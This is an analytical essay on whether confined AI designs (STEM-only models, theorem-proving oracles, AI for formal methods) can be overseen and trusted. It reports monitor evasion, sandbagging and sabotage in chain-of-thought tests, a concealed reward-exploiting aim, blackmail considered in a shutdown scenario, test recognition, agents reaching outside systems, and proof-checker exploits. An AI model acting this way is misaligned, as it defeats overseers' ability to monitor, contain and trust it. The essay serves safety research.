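Nobody appears to have published a test of social reasoning on a model trained only on scientific and technical material. Such a test would be most informative in a larger experiment comparing two groups of models trained with equal computing power. One group would train only on science, mathematics, code and synthetic problems, and the other on a general mixture that included science. Both would then go through the same further training, with rewards a machine could calculate, such as whether a proof checks. Human ratings would not be used, because they would teach both groups about people and spoil the comparison.

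The science test would use new research problems whose answers a machine can check. For the test on people, researchers could adapt questions like those in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), which examined the general language model GPT-3. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a bag. A factual question asks where the keys are, and a question about mental states asks where Anna will look. GPT-3 answered 90 to 100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55 to 60% of those about mental states.

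The factual questions matter because a STEM-only model might fail simply by not understanding the story. The general models are needed for comparison because GPT-3 did badly even though it had read about people. A low score would therefore show that STEM-only training had worked only if a general model trained on the same budget scored much higher. The researchers should also test whether a model can predict which of two reports a reviewer will approve, since this is closer to the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant described. They should then give each model a chapter of psychology and test it again.

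Rathi and Radford's way of measuring lost ability would work for both science and understanding people. Suppose a STEM-only model that used 1,000 units of computing power does as well on research problems as a general model that used 500, and as well at predicting people as one that used a single unit. The developer has needed twice the computing power to reach the same scientific ability, but a thousand times the computing power to reach the same ability to predict people. A cautious company might accept that. If the model did only as well at research as a general model that used 5 units, it would have needed 200 times the computing power, and Shah would have been right to bet against it. If it predicted people about as well as the general models did, it would have learned enough about them from traces in scientific text, and STEM AI would lose its main safety advantage however good its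 mathematics was.

The experiment would be expensive. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for exam questions to show whether filtering had worked, and research problems are far harder. A company would therefore have to spend nearly as much as a leading model costs on one that might be unable to hold a conversation. A cheaper version could train models of several sizes, test them on olympiad problems, and measure whether the scientific ability lost by filtering out text about people grows or shrinks as the models get larger. If the loss shrank steadily, a company would have a reason to pay for the full test.

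## Can overseers keep such a system inside its domain?

Even if an experiment like this showed that a model can be good at science while knowing little about people, its owners would still have to keep it that way once people started using it.

### What each proposal assumes about deployment

STEM AI needs tools that show when the system is reasoning about subjects outside its domain. Overseers have to keep checking after training ends, because the system can still learn about people from the questions it receives. They must notice if it starts modelling people and have the authority to stop it.

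The theorem-proving oracle doesn't need such tools, because its safety doesn't depend on what the system thinks about. Instead, on every run, the system must have no way out of its sealed computer, and the checker must release only one digit, at a set time, about a statement that people chose beforehand.

AI for formal methods requires people to deploy no software without its proof, which takes discipline. Suppose an engineer changes the water tank's controller so that the pump starts below 49 instead of 50, to save electricity. The old proof does not cover this faulty version. The town is protected only if somebody must rerun the checker before installing any change, however small or urgent. Overseers also need to contain the AI system while it writes the software.

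### Telling two kinds of thought apart

Kumar and Garrabrant argued in 2019 that human models are dangerous. In a later conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said their essay had left out what he now considered the strongest reason to avoid human models, which is that avoiding them makes a system easier to oversee (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*).

Both men described modelling people as "close" to manipulating them. Garrabrant thought that a system that models people is more likely to start manipulating them, but by "close" he mainly meant that overseers looking inside the system would struggle to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them.

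Overseers of an AI confined to physics would have to distinguish superhuman thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Garrabrant thought researchers might learn to do this if they really tried for 20 years or so. If the system is allowed to model people, its overseers would have to distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones, and he saw "no hope" of doing that.

For example, suppose a system explains a bridge design to a nervous client. It has to consider what she knows, what worries her and which words will reassure her, whether it intends to be honest or to mislead her. An inspector who detects these thoughts would still have to work out what the system was using them for. If the system's only job is to design the bridge, it shouldn't be thinking about the client at all, so the inspector only has to detect thoughts about her.

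The difference affects how many false alarms overseers must deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of a system's answers is manipulative and that an inspection tool catches 99% of those. In a million answers, it would catch 99 of the 100 manipulative ones. A tool that only has to spot thoughts about people might raise a false alarm on one honest answer in 1,000, which would leave overseers with about 1,100 alarms to investigate. A tool that has to tell manipulative thoughts from similar honest ones might raise a false alarm on one honest answer in five. Overseers would then have about 200,000 alarms and would probably stop investigating them.

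Garrabrant imagined something like a check for mutual information between the system's internals and people, but he thought that true mutual information would be impractical to calculate and that the right concept did not exist yet. He compared it to a check on a credit-scoring model, where a lender can test whether the model's last layer reveals an applicant's race and train the model until it does not. He wanted a much better version of this for thoughts about people.

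A listener asked whether a system confined in this way would be allowed to reason about agents in general. A system that knew nothing about humans might still attack whoever was running it, as long as that person was an agent. Garrabrant found this less frightening than a system that models humans, but still frightening. He worried that a system might have to reason about agents to do anything very powerful, which would doom many plans. Shah thought overseers would probably have to forbid such reasoning too. That would shrink the permitted domain, since game theory and much of computer science are about agents.

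### What overseers would give up

Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He objected that avoiding human models also means giving up human feedback on how the system reasons, because a system that has to satisfy human graders will probably learn about them. He thought this feedback could make systems much safer. If people grade only the results, they can't discourage a bad way of reaching them. For example, a team that scores new alloys by their measured strength will reward a system that fools the measuring equipment.

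Garrabrant accepted that a system that had to discover how to reason through long trial and error might reason in an alien way that people could not follow. He at first suggested that human feedback might be the riskier choice, but later said he was unsure and claimed only that the risks differed in kind. Nobody guides the system's reasoning without the feedback, but overseers who give it may be unable to draw a clear line between good and bad thoughts. He wanted researchers to work on both approaches, partly because few were working on how to avoid human models.

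Shah thought a system's task usually matters more than the source of its feedback, so he favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, while people continued to guide its reasoning.

Shah thought STEM AI was the safer approach for a system somewhat smarter than people, but he feared it far more at much higher levels of ability. If the system had goals, it would probably want more resources, and so have a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It might learn quickly and then turn on its overseers. Garrabrant agreed that people should not rely on STEM AI forever, since at some point they would have to give AI systems human values.

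Neither changed his mind much. Shah ended slightly more interested in avoiding human models, because feedback on reasoning might add unnecessary risks to some systems, but he still would not have put resources into it. They traced much of their disagreement to the question of how well people will be able to oversee a system's reasoning. There is now more evidence on that question.

### Reading what a model does not write

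In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its working state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how small changes in h would affect the model's final state, from which it chooses its words, both at that point and later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They could then read any state by calculating:

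scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here norm is a standard rescaling step, and U is the model's table for turning its final state into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the current state makes the model more likely to output at some point, even if it never does.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens before Claude answers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern was part of the reasoning.

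This is encouraging for the easier of Garrabrant's two tasks. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the protein's function appeared in the lens, and when it solved a mathematical problem, the intermediate steps appeared in order. If a system designing a bridge started thinking about people, an inspector would have a good chance of noticing words like "client" or "persuade" in the lens among those about loads and materials.

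The evidence on the harder task is mixed. In one test, the researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, and an older lens method found neither word. So a tool can sometimes find a concealed aim in a system with extensive knowledge of people, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Garrabrant's view.

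Another test supports him. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens as it read the emails, although this model never threatened blackmail in that test. Evidently, a model that considers blackmail and rejects it can produce the same words in the lens as one that is planning it.

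The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its earlier good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on its suspicion that the scenario was not real. Overseers who test a STEM AI before release will have the same problem if it can recognise a test.

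The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If "client", "mislead" and "rival" appeared together, the system might be planning to mislead the client, or might suspect a rival of doing so. Tools that describe a model's state in full sentences could tell these cases apart, but the researchers warn that such tools need more computation and may describe things that are not there.

Some processing does not show up in the lens. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. If training had made a kind of manipulation as habitual as continuing a passage in its own language, the lens might miss it too. The researchers call the lens a useful addition to other methods but do not claim that monitoring it would be enough.

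The lens might reveal less about a STEM AI's understanding of people than about Claude's, because it can only name concepts for which the model has a word. Claude has many words about people. A system trained on little besides equations and code might work out some regularity in human behaviour by itself but have no word for it, so the lens could not name it.

Anthropic invited outside comments on the work. Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose internals are public. He expected the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting what to investigate. He did not expect it to flag everything important, and he thought it would raise many false alarms.

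### Reading what a model writes

Overseers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

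These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was concealing reasoning inside innocent-looking text about something else, which suggested that it could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, a STEM AI would find it hard to hide a long, complicated plan, because it would have to write much of the plan down.

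This protection lasts only while long reasoning has to be written down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers several times so a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

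OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning. Auditors would then have to rely more on tools that examine the model's internals, such as the J-lens, but the J-lens's developers do not think it is enough on its own.

### Isolation

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached external computer systems. OpenAI listed stricter isolation among the precautions it took in developing and using Astra and similar models.

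The agents in these cases were general-purpose systems trained on a very wide range of human writing. The cases are evidence against the assumption that developers can isolate a capable system, but they do not show whether a system that had read only mathematics would have done the same. They are weaker evidence against the strict oracle, which would output a single digit and have no network connection. They apply more strongly to AI for formal methods, because programs such as Safeguarded AI aim to have many agents write software and proofs in parallel, and those agents need working computers with tools, much like the agents in the tests.

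Inspecting a STEM AI for thoughts about people would not reveal an attempt to exploit software flaws. Computer security is a technical subject, and a system trained on code and mathematics could become very good at finding such flaws. It would not need to model anyone to exploit one. An inspector would see it reasoning about memory and file permissions, as a STEM AI working on software should. This reasoning would not cross Garrabrant's line between physics and people, so STEM AI seems to need isolation as well as inspection.

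### Pressure to widen access

A confined system that works well would give its owners a reason to loosen the confinement. Suppose a company's oracle has confirmed 200 theorems without trouble. Its engineers ask to read the proofs, because a proof would show them how to solve related problems. Later they run out of good theorems and, like Alice in Yudkowsky's dialogue, want the system to suggest its own. Then they connect it to a library of published results so that it stops repeating known work. Each step has an obvious benefit. The 200 successes are weak evidence of what the system would do with more freedom, because they all happened under confinement, but they would make each step look low-risk.

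Owners could undo some restrictions much faster than others. They could connect a sealed computer to a network with a cable, or waive a proof requirement with one manager's signature. Giving a STEM AI a thorough knowledge of people would probably take a lot of further training, judging by how well O'Brien's filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject, but its owners could paste a psychology textbook into a prompt in seconds.

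Competition would add to the pressure. After the news about Astra's design, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told OpenAI that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. According to Fortune, he urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. A similar standard could set the limits on a confined system's access, so that no company would lose business by keeping to them.

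Such a standard would be easiest to enforce on AI for formal methods, because an inspector can run the checker on the software a company has installed. Inspectors could examine an oracle's containment, though the escapes in 2026 suggest they might miss flaws in it. For STEM AI, they would have to establish which subjects a system is not reasoning about, which no existing tool can do reliably.

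## What a checked proof guarantees and what it leaves open

Even if an inspector runs the checker on a company's software and the proof passes, the software could be unsafe because the checker has a bug, the formal statement differs from what people meant, or the world doesn't behave as the statement assumes. New evidence about the first two problems emerged in the second half of 2026. The argument about the third is older and harder to settle.

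### A false proof that passed

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a purported refutation, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. The refutation was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

De Moura explained the bug in an August post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in how the kernel handles nested types, whose members contain collections of other members, such as a family tree in which each person comes with a list of smaller trees. For these types, the kernel generates a special version of the collection type. Some collection types carry a parameter, a kind of label, that none of their contents mention.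 The generated version left that label out, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression in the label's place to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction.

This is as bad as a checker bug can be, because anything follows from a contradiction:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Here P can be any statement. Once the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it will also accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, so a 1 from the checker no longer gives any information about the statement.

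Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later that made the kernel check the labels it had skipped. An attacker could reach the bug only with a program that passed a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary code would have caught the error.

De Moura called this an implementation bug and said Lean's underlying theory had no hole. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Separate support for Lean's theory comes from a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which Hales cites. It shows how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic, so a contradiction in that relative would also be a contradiction in set theory with some additional axioms.

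### Adding more checkers

The usual defence against kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The main independent kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

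The false refutation had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression that the file put there. The nanoda bug had already been fixed by the time anyone reported the Lean bug. De Moura concluded that independent kernels still work, since the attack needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels.

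How much a second kernel helps depends on who submits the proofs. If each kernel misses one honest mistake in a million and their bugs are unrelated, only one honest mistake in a trillion will get past both. But a hostile prover can search for a single text that both kernels accept, and the Collatz file shows that such a text can exist even when the bugs are unrelated.

Kernels can also share bugs. The checker lean4lean had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its authors had copied that part of the design. In August, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed another bug and reported that the checker nanoda had also accepted the false proof that exploited it. They believed lean4lean did not have this bug.

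AI systems are now good at finding these faults. The developers of Lean (2026) had already fixed a different kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another that he had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it, and Nanoda caught both. The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in one of Lean's text-handling functions, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct.

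An untrusted prover might look for a bug in the checker when it cannot find a real proof. Developers can use similar models to find the bugs first, but this protects them less if the oracle is far more capable than those models, and its designers expect it to be very capable.

Several of these attacks also depended on a hostile program running alongside the kernel. A Lean file is a program as well as a proof, so opening one can run code hidden by its author. As a precaution, users can write the theorem they want in one file and have a tool called Comparator check whether a separate submission proves exactly that theorem from a short list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also run nanoda. But the developers of Lean (2026) warned that the bug behind the Collatz file could get past Comparator too, and advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

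A much larger test came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, certified it the next day, after running several checkers on an exported file that contains the proof but no executable code.

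Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof, which is a stronger safeguard than adding another ordinary kernel. But somebody has to check those proofs, and the checkers still run on ordinary hardware. An oracle's operator could check an inert file in the same way, using several kernels, some with correctness proofs.

### Proving the right statement

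Even a perfect checker can confirm only the statement that people give it. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts shows that it can be hard to tell what that statement is. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not. This is only weak evidence in Lean's favour, because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and the three withdrawals amount to a single event if they all had the same mistake.

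Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that people testing AI-written Lean code should first ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one. It gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are whole numbers and n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes this version false. Lean accepts the definition because it is a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it can exist, so anyone who tried to prove it would notice the mistake.

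A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check. Suppose somebody swaps two numbers in the tank theorem and writes `5 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 2` for the town's draw-off. No number is both at least 5 and at most 2, so the theorem now describes an impossible situation. Lean will accept a proof of it for any controller, including one that never turns the pump on. A simple precaution is to ask for a second proof that at least one draw-off satisfies the assumptions.

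This kind of review gets harder as statements get longer. The blog cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's system proved a version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions in that version take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. According to the post, the strongest evidence that this version is right is that the system proved it. The reasoning is presumably that a mistaken definition usually makes a theorem false, and so impossible to prove. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but a system that wrote both the definitions and the proof could choose definitions that made the theorem easy if it were trying to mislead people.

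A claim that a paper "is checked in Lean" can also mean less than readers assume. Xena counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

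People also have to compile the code, which means getting Lean to process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also kept the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He had no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run them systematically on the whole release.

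The Riemann proof avoided most of these difficulties because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that reviewers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The prover had no influence over the statement's wording, as the strict oracle also requires.

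Even when the formal statement is clear, people can describe it wrongly. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The company presented this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. After the Lean code became public, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI had proved. If he is right, the announcement was misleading even if the Lean proof is entirely correct.

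### The Navier–Stokes dispute

People may also assume that a Lean proof confirms the written proof that comes with it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow governed by them can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and published a 166-page paper with Lean code. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to produce the proof, and the work in Lean took another 17 hours.

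A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they contain different arguments. One of their examples is an estimate that controls the solution of an equation by controlling its input, a function F. The paper's version is:

size of the solution's first m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F's first m + 4 derivatives

To derive this, the paper breaks F into waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, but the four extra derivatives reduce it by a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁴, leaving a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻². These contributions add up to a finite total.

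The closest Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's estimate because it requires more derivatives of F (m + 5) to reach the same conclusion. It can still be useful in a proof because F is smooth (it has derivatives of every order), but it cannot be cited as a check of the paper's estimate. In the other example, the two proofs bound the effect of pressure with different formulas, derived by different methods.

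Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. An AI system receives a theorem in Lean and a written proof to use as a guide, then revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one, and if the written proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

In one small test, ChatGPT silently corrected a deliberately wrong proof when asked to translate it into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT changed the factors to (x + 1)(x − 1)² and returned a valid proof.

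Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a translator that always gets the meaning right, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as the researchers did.

The theorem itself is less disputed. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen also thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution.

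The mismatch therefore undermines confidence in the 166 pages. Mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas, or understand why the theorem is true, still have to check the written argument in the usual way. Similarly, if an AI system wrote verified controller software and explained in English why it was safe, the check would cover only the software. An engineer who relied on the explanation when changing the software could introduce a fault.

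The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a related objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this belief basically an appeal to authority because he has not gone through the argument himself. Friedman wants mathematicians to keep testing arguments themselves, but an oracle that releases only one digit would give them no argument to test.

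### When the world differs from the model

A proof about a physical system also depends on a description of the world. The tank theorem assumes that the town draws between 2 and 5 at each step. If a pipe burst and 60 drained out in one step, the tank would run dry even from its highest permitted level, 54, where the pump would be off. Lean would still correctly accept the proof, because the theorem covers only draws between 2 and 5. A monitor for unusual draws would detect the burst, but only once the tank was empty.

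Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this problem is general. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, he thought, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. Engineers have known this for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed it.

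If the tank's gauge reads 50 when the level is 49, the pump stays off and the level can fall to 44, just below the permitted range, as it could with the faulty controller that filled below 49. If the engineers include in the model that the gauge may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, they can prove that the level stays between 44 and 55. The top of the range rises as well, because the pump may now run when the true level is almost 51 and raise it to almost 55. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, but it now depends on the gauge never being wrong by more than 1.

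In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argued that a world model does not solve the safety problem but has just "moved it around a bit", because advocates still have to convince people that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and examining each danger directly.

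He also thinks that proving things about AI models is hopeless. Even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The usual simplification, which treats the parameters as exact although computers round them, would make the conclusions irrelevant.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example was a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesisers should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA in people does. His objection is strong if "safe" means harmless to people, but weaker against Tegmark and Omohundro's narrower idea of a machine that refuses to make certain known pathogens. Engineers can prove that a program compares each order with a list, though that proof would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing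 from the list.

Hatfield-Dodds still likes verified software and wants it to be part of a wider portfolio, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety. In his view, even if every tool were verified, people could turn one into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best and sends its answers to a robot.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about systems built without that in mind. People can write programs that are easy to verify, even though the halting problem rules out a general method for verifying every possible program. He also argued that physicists already know all the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and machines. He acknowledged that replacing existing systems would be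 very difficult.

His claim about physics does not answer Dickson's point about data. Nobody could use the laws of particle physics to predict when a particular pipe will burst without knowing about its rust, its joints and any lorry about to drive over it. Engineers instead use measured strengths and safety margins, which are also assumptions that can fail.

His claim about design is more useful, as the tank example illustrates. The engineers could install a valve at the outlet that can't pass more than 5 per step. A burst further down the line, predicted or not, could then drain no more than the proof allows. The proof would depend on the valve, which the engineers can test and inspect, instead of on every pipe in town. The valve could still fail, and the tank could crack. The town also couldn't draw more than 5 per step to fight a large fire, so the engineers would have to decide whether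 the guarantee was worth that limit.

This works best when the surroundings are also designed, because the behaviour of a processor is much easier to describe exactly than that of a river. Even for software, some properties are much harder to prove than others. Another participant in the discussion with Omohundro pointed out that proving a program secure against attack is very different from proving that it will never harm anything else. An ordinary-looking sequence of requests might trigger an unknown fault in somebody's database, and to rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might ever contact.

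Omohundro said in the same discussion that he was mainly interested in protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. That goal is much narrower than proving an AI system safe in everything it does, and Dickson's objections have less force against it.

### What each proposal depends on

Trust in a theorem-proving oracle's results depends mainly on the proof checker and the statement being proved. People who ask only about pure mathematics don't need a world model, but those who ask whether a bridge design meets its safety rules and then build the bridge need one as much as any engineer does.

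Bugs in the checker are also a particular problem for the strictest oracle, because it destroys the proof. After the Collatz refutation, people could take the file apart, find the fault and run the file again on a repaired kernel. If the oracle had destroyed the file, nobody could have rechecked it and corrected the false 1. The operator could run several kernels before destroying the proof and report a 1 only if all of them accepted it. The operator could also keep the proof sealed and recheck it whenever somebody fixes a kernel, but each new result would give people another digit to read.

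The guarantee from AI for formal methods depends on the checker, the statement and the world model. People can keep the proof and check it again later. But a controller may run for 20 years in a town that grows and changes, so somebody has to keep checking that its assumptions are still true.

STEM AI depends on none of these unless people ask it for proofs. If it suggests a new alloy, they can make a sample and measure its strength. The test would show whether the answer was good, but the system's safety would still depend on how little it knew about people. If they want it to prove theorems, they can send its proofs to a checker, but they would then have to make sure that the checker and the theorem statements were right.

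## Would a confined system be useful enough to matter?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob agrees that the strict oracle might work but calls it useless. Alice objects that people could ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Nobody knew the answer when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, but Alpöge and Claude found a proof in November 2026, so people can now compare Bob's argument with what the proof changed.

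### Bob's case

Bob accepts that the oracle could do impressive mathematics, but when Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. Yudkowsky calls a use of AI a *pivotal achievement* if it is large enough to end the immediate danger from other, unsafe AI systems. An oracle that safely proves theorems would not stop a careless company from building a dangerous system. Bob sees progress in mathematics as one more contribution among many, and he suspects people of promoting whatever they enjoy working on.

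He also thinks a safer system is the better choice only if the gain in safety makes up for the loss in usefulness. Suppose a general AI system has a 10% chance of being safe and, if it is safe, a 90% chance of ending the danger, which gives a 9% chance of success overall. An oracle with a 99% chance of being safe but only a 5% chance of ending the danger if safe would have about a 5% chance overall. The general system would then be the better choice, even though it is much less likely to be safe.

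This calculation leaves out the consequences of each system's failure. An unsafe general system might cause the disaster itself, whereas people could still try something else if an oracle turned out to be useless. This difference matters more if dangerous systems are decades away than if a rival will finish one next year.

Bob's other argument is that most of the effort at MIRI went into thinking up theorems. When Alice says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years, he replies that he and his colleagues very rarely know exactly which theorem they want but not whether it is true. In MIRI's whole history, he says, that situation has perhaps lasted seven days at a time. If they had owned the oracle from the beginning, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would have gained "a week or a month".

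For example, researchers might want to prove that an AI system will let people switch it off. They first have to decide what "let" means, including whether a system lets its operator switch it off if it leaves the switch alone but talks her out of using it. They have no statement to give the oracle until they settle questions like this, and the proof may then take only an afternoon.

### What STEM AI would leave undone

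Hubinger had a similar worry about STEM AI. He thought people could not use it to align other AI systems, so it might advance technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment. For instance, a STEM AI could design a chip that halves the cost of training, and a company that had never thought about deception could use the chip to train a larger general model a year earlier.

His claim is strongest for the parts of alignment that concern people, such as working out what they want or whether a system is misleading them. Other parts look more like ordinary engineering. A STEM AI might find a faster way to search a network's internal numbers for patterns, which overseers could use on other systems, but it couldn't tell them which patterns amount to deception. If they also forbade it to reason about agents of any kind, as Shah thought they probably should, it couldn't help with much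 of MIRI's theory either.

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded in *Thoughts on Human Models* that it is hard to see how to put a system without human models to good use. They asked how solving a complex task that doesn't depend on people, such as theorem proving or building objects atom by atom, would lead to a good future. If a superintelligent system doesn't encode people's values, giving everyone or only a few people access to it would not obviously produce a future that reflects those values. For example, a machine that can assemble any molecule will make medicines or nerve agents, depending on what its owner wants.

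### Cures, materials and strategic leads

A pivotal achievement is a very high standard. Most people who look forward to advanced AI probably want better medicine, new materials and cheap clean energy, and a STEM AI could work on all of these. Such advances were one of Hubinger's main hopes for it.

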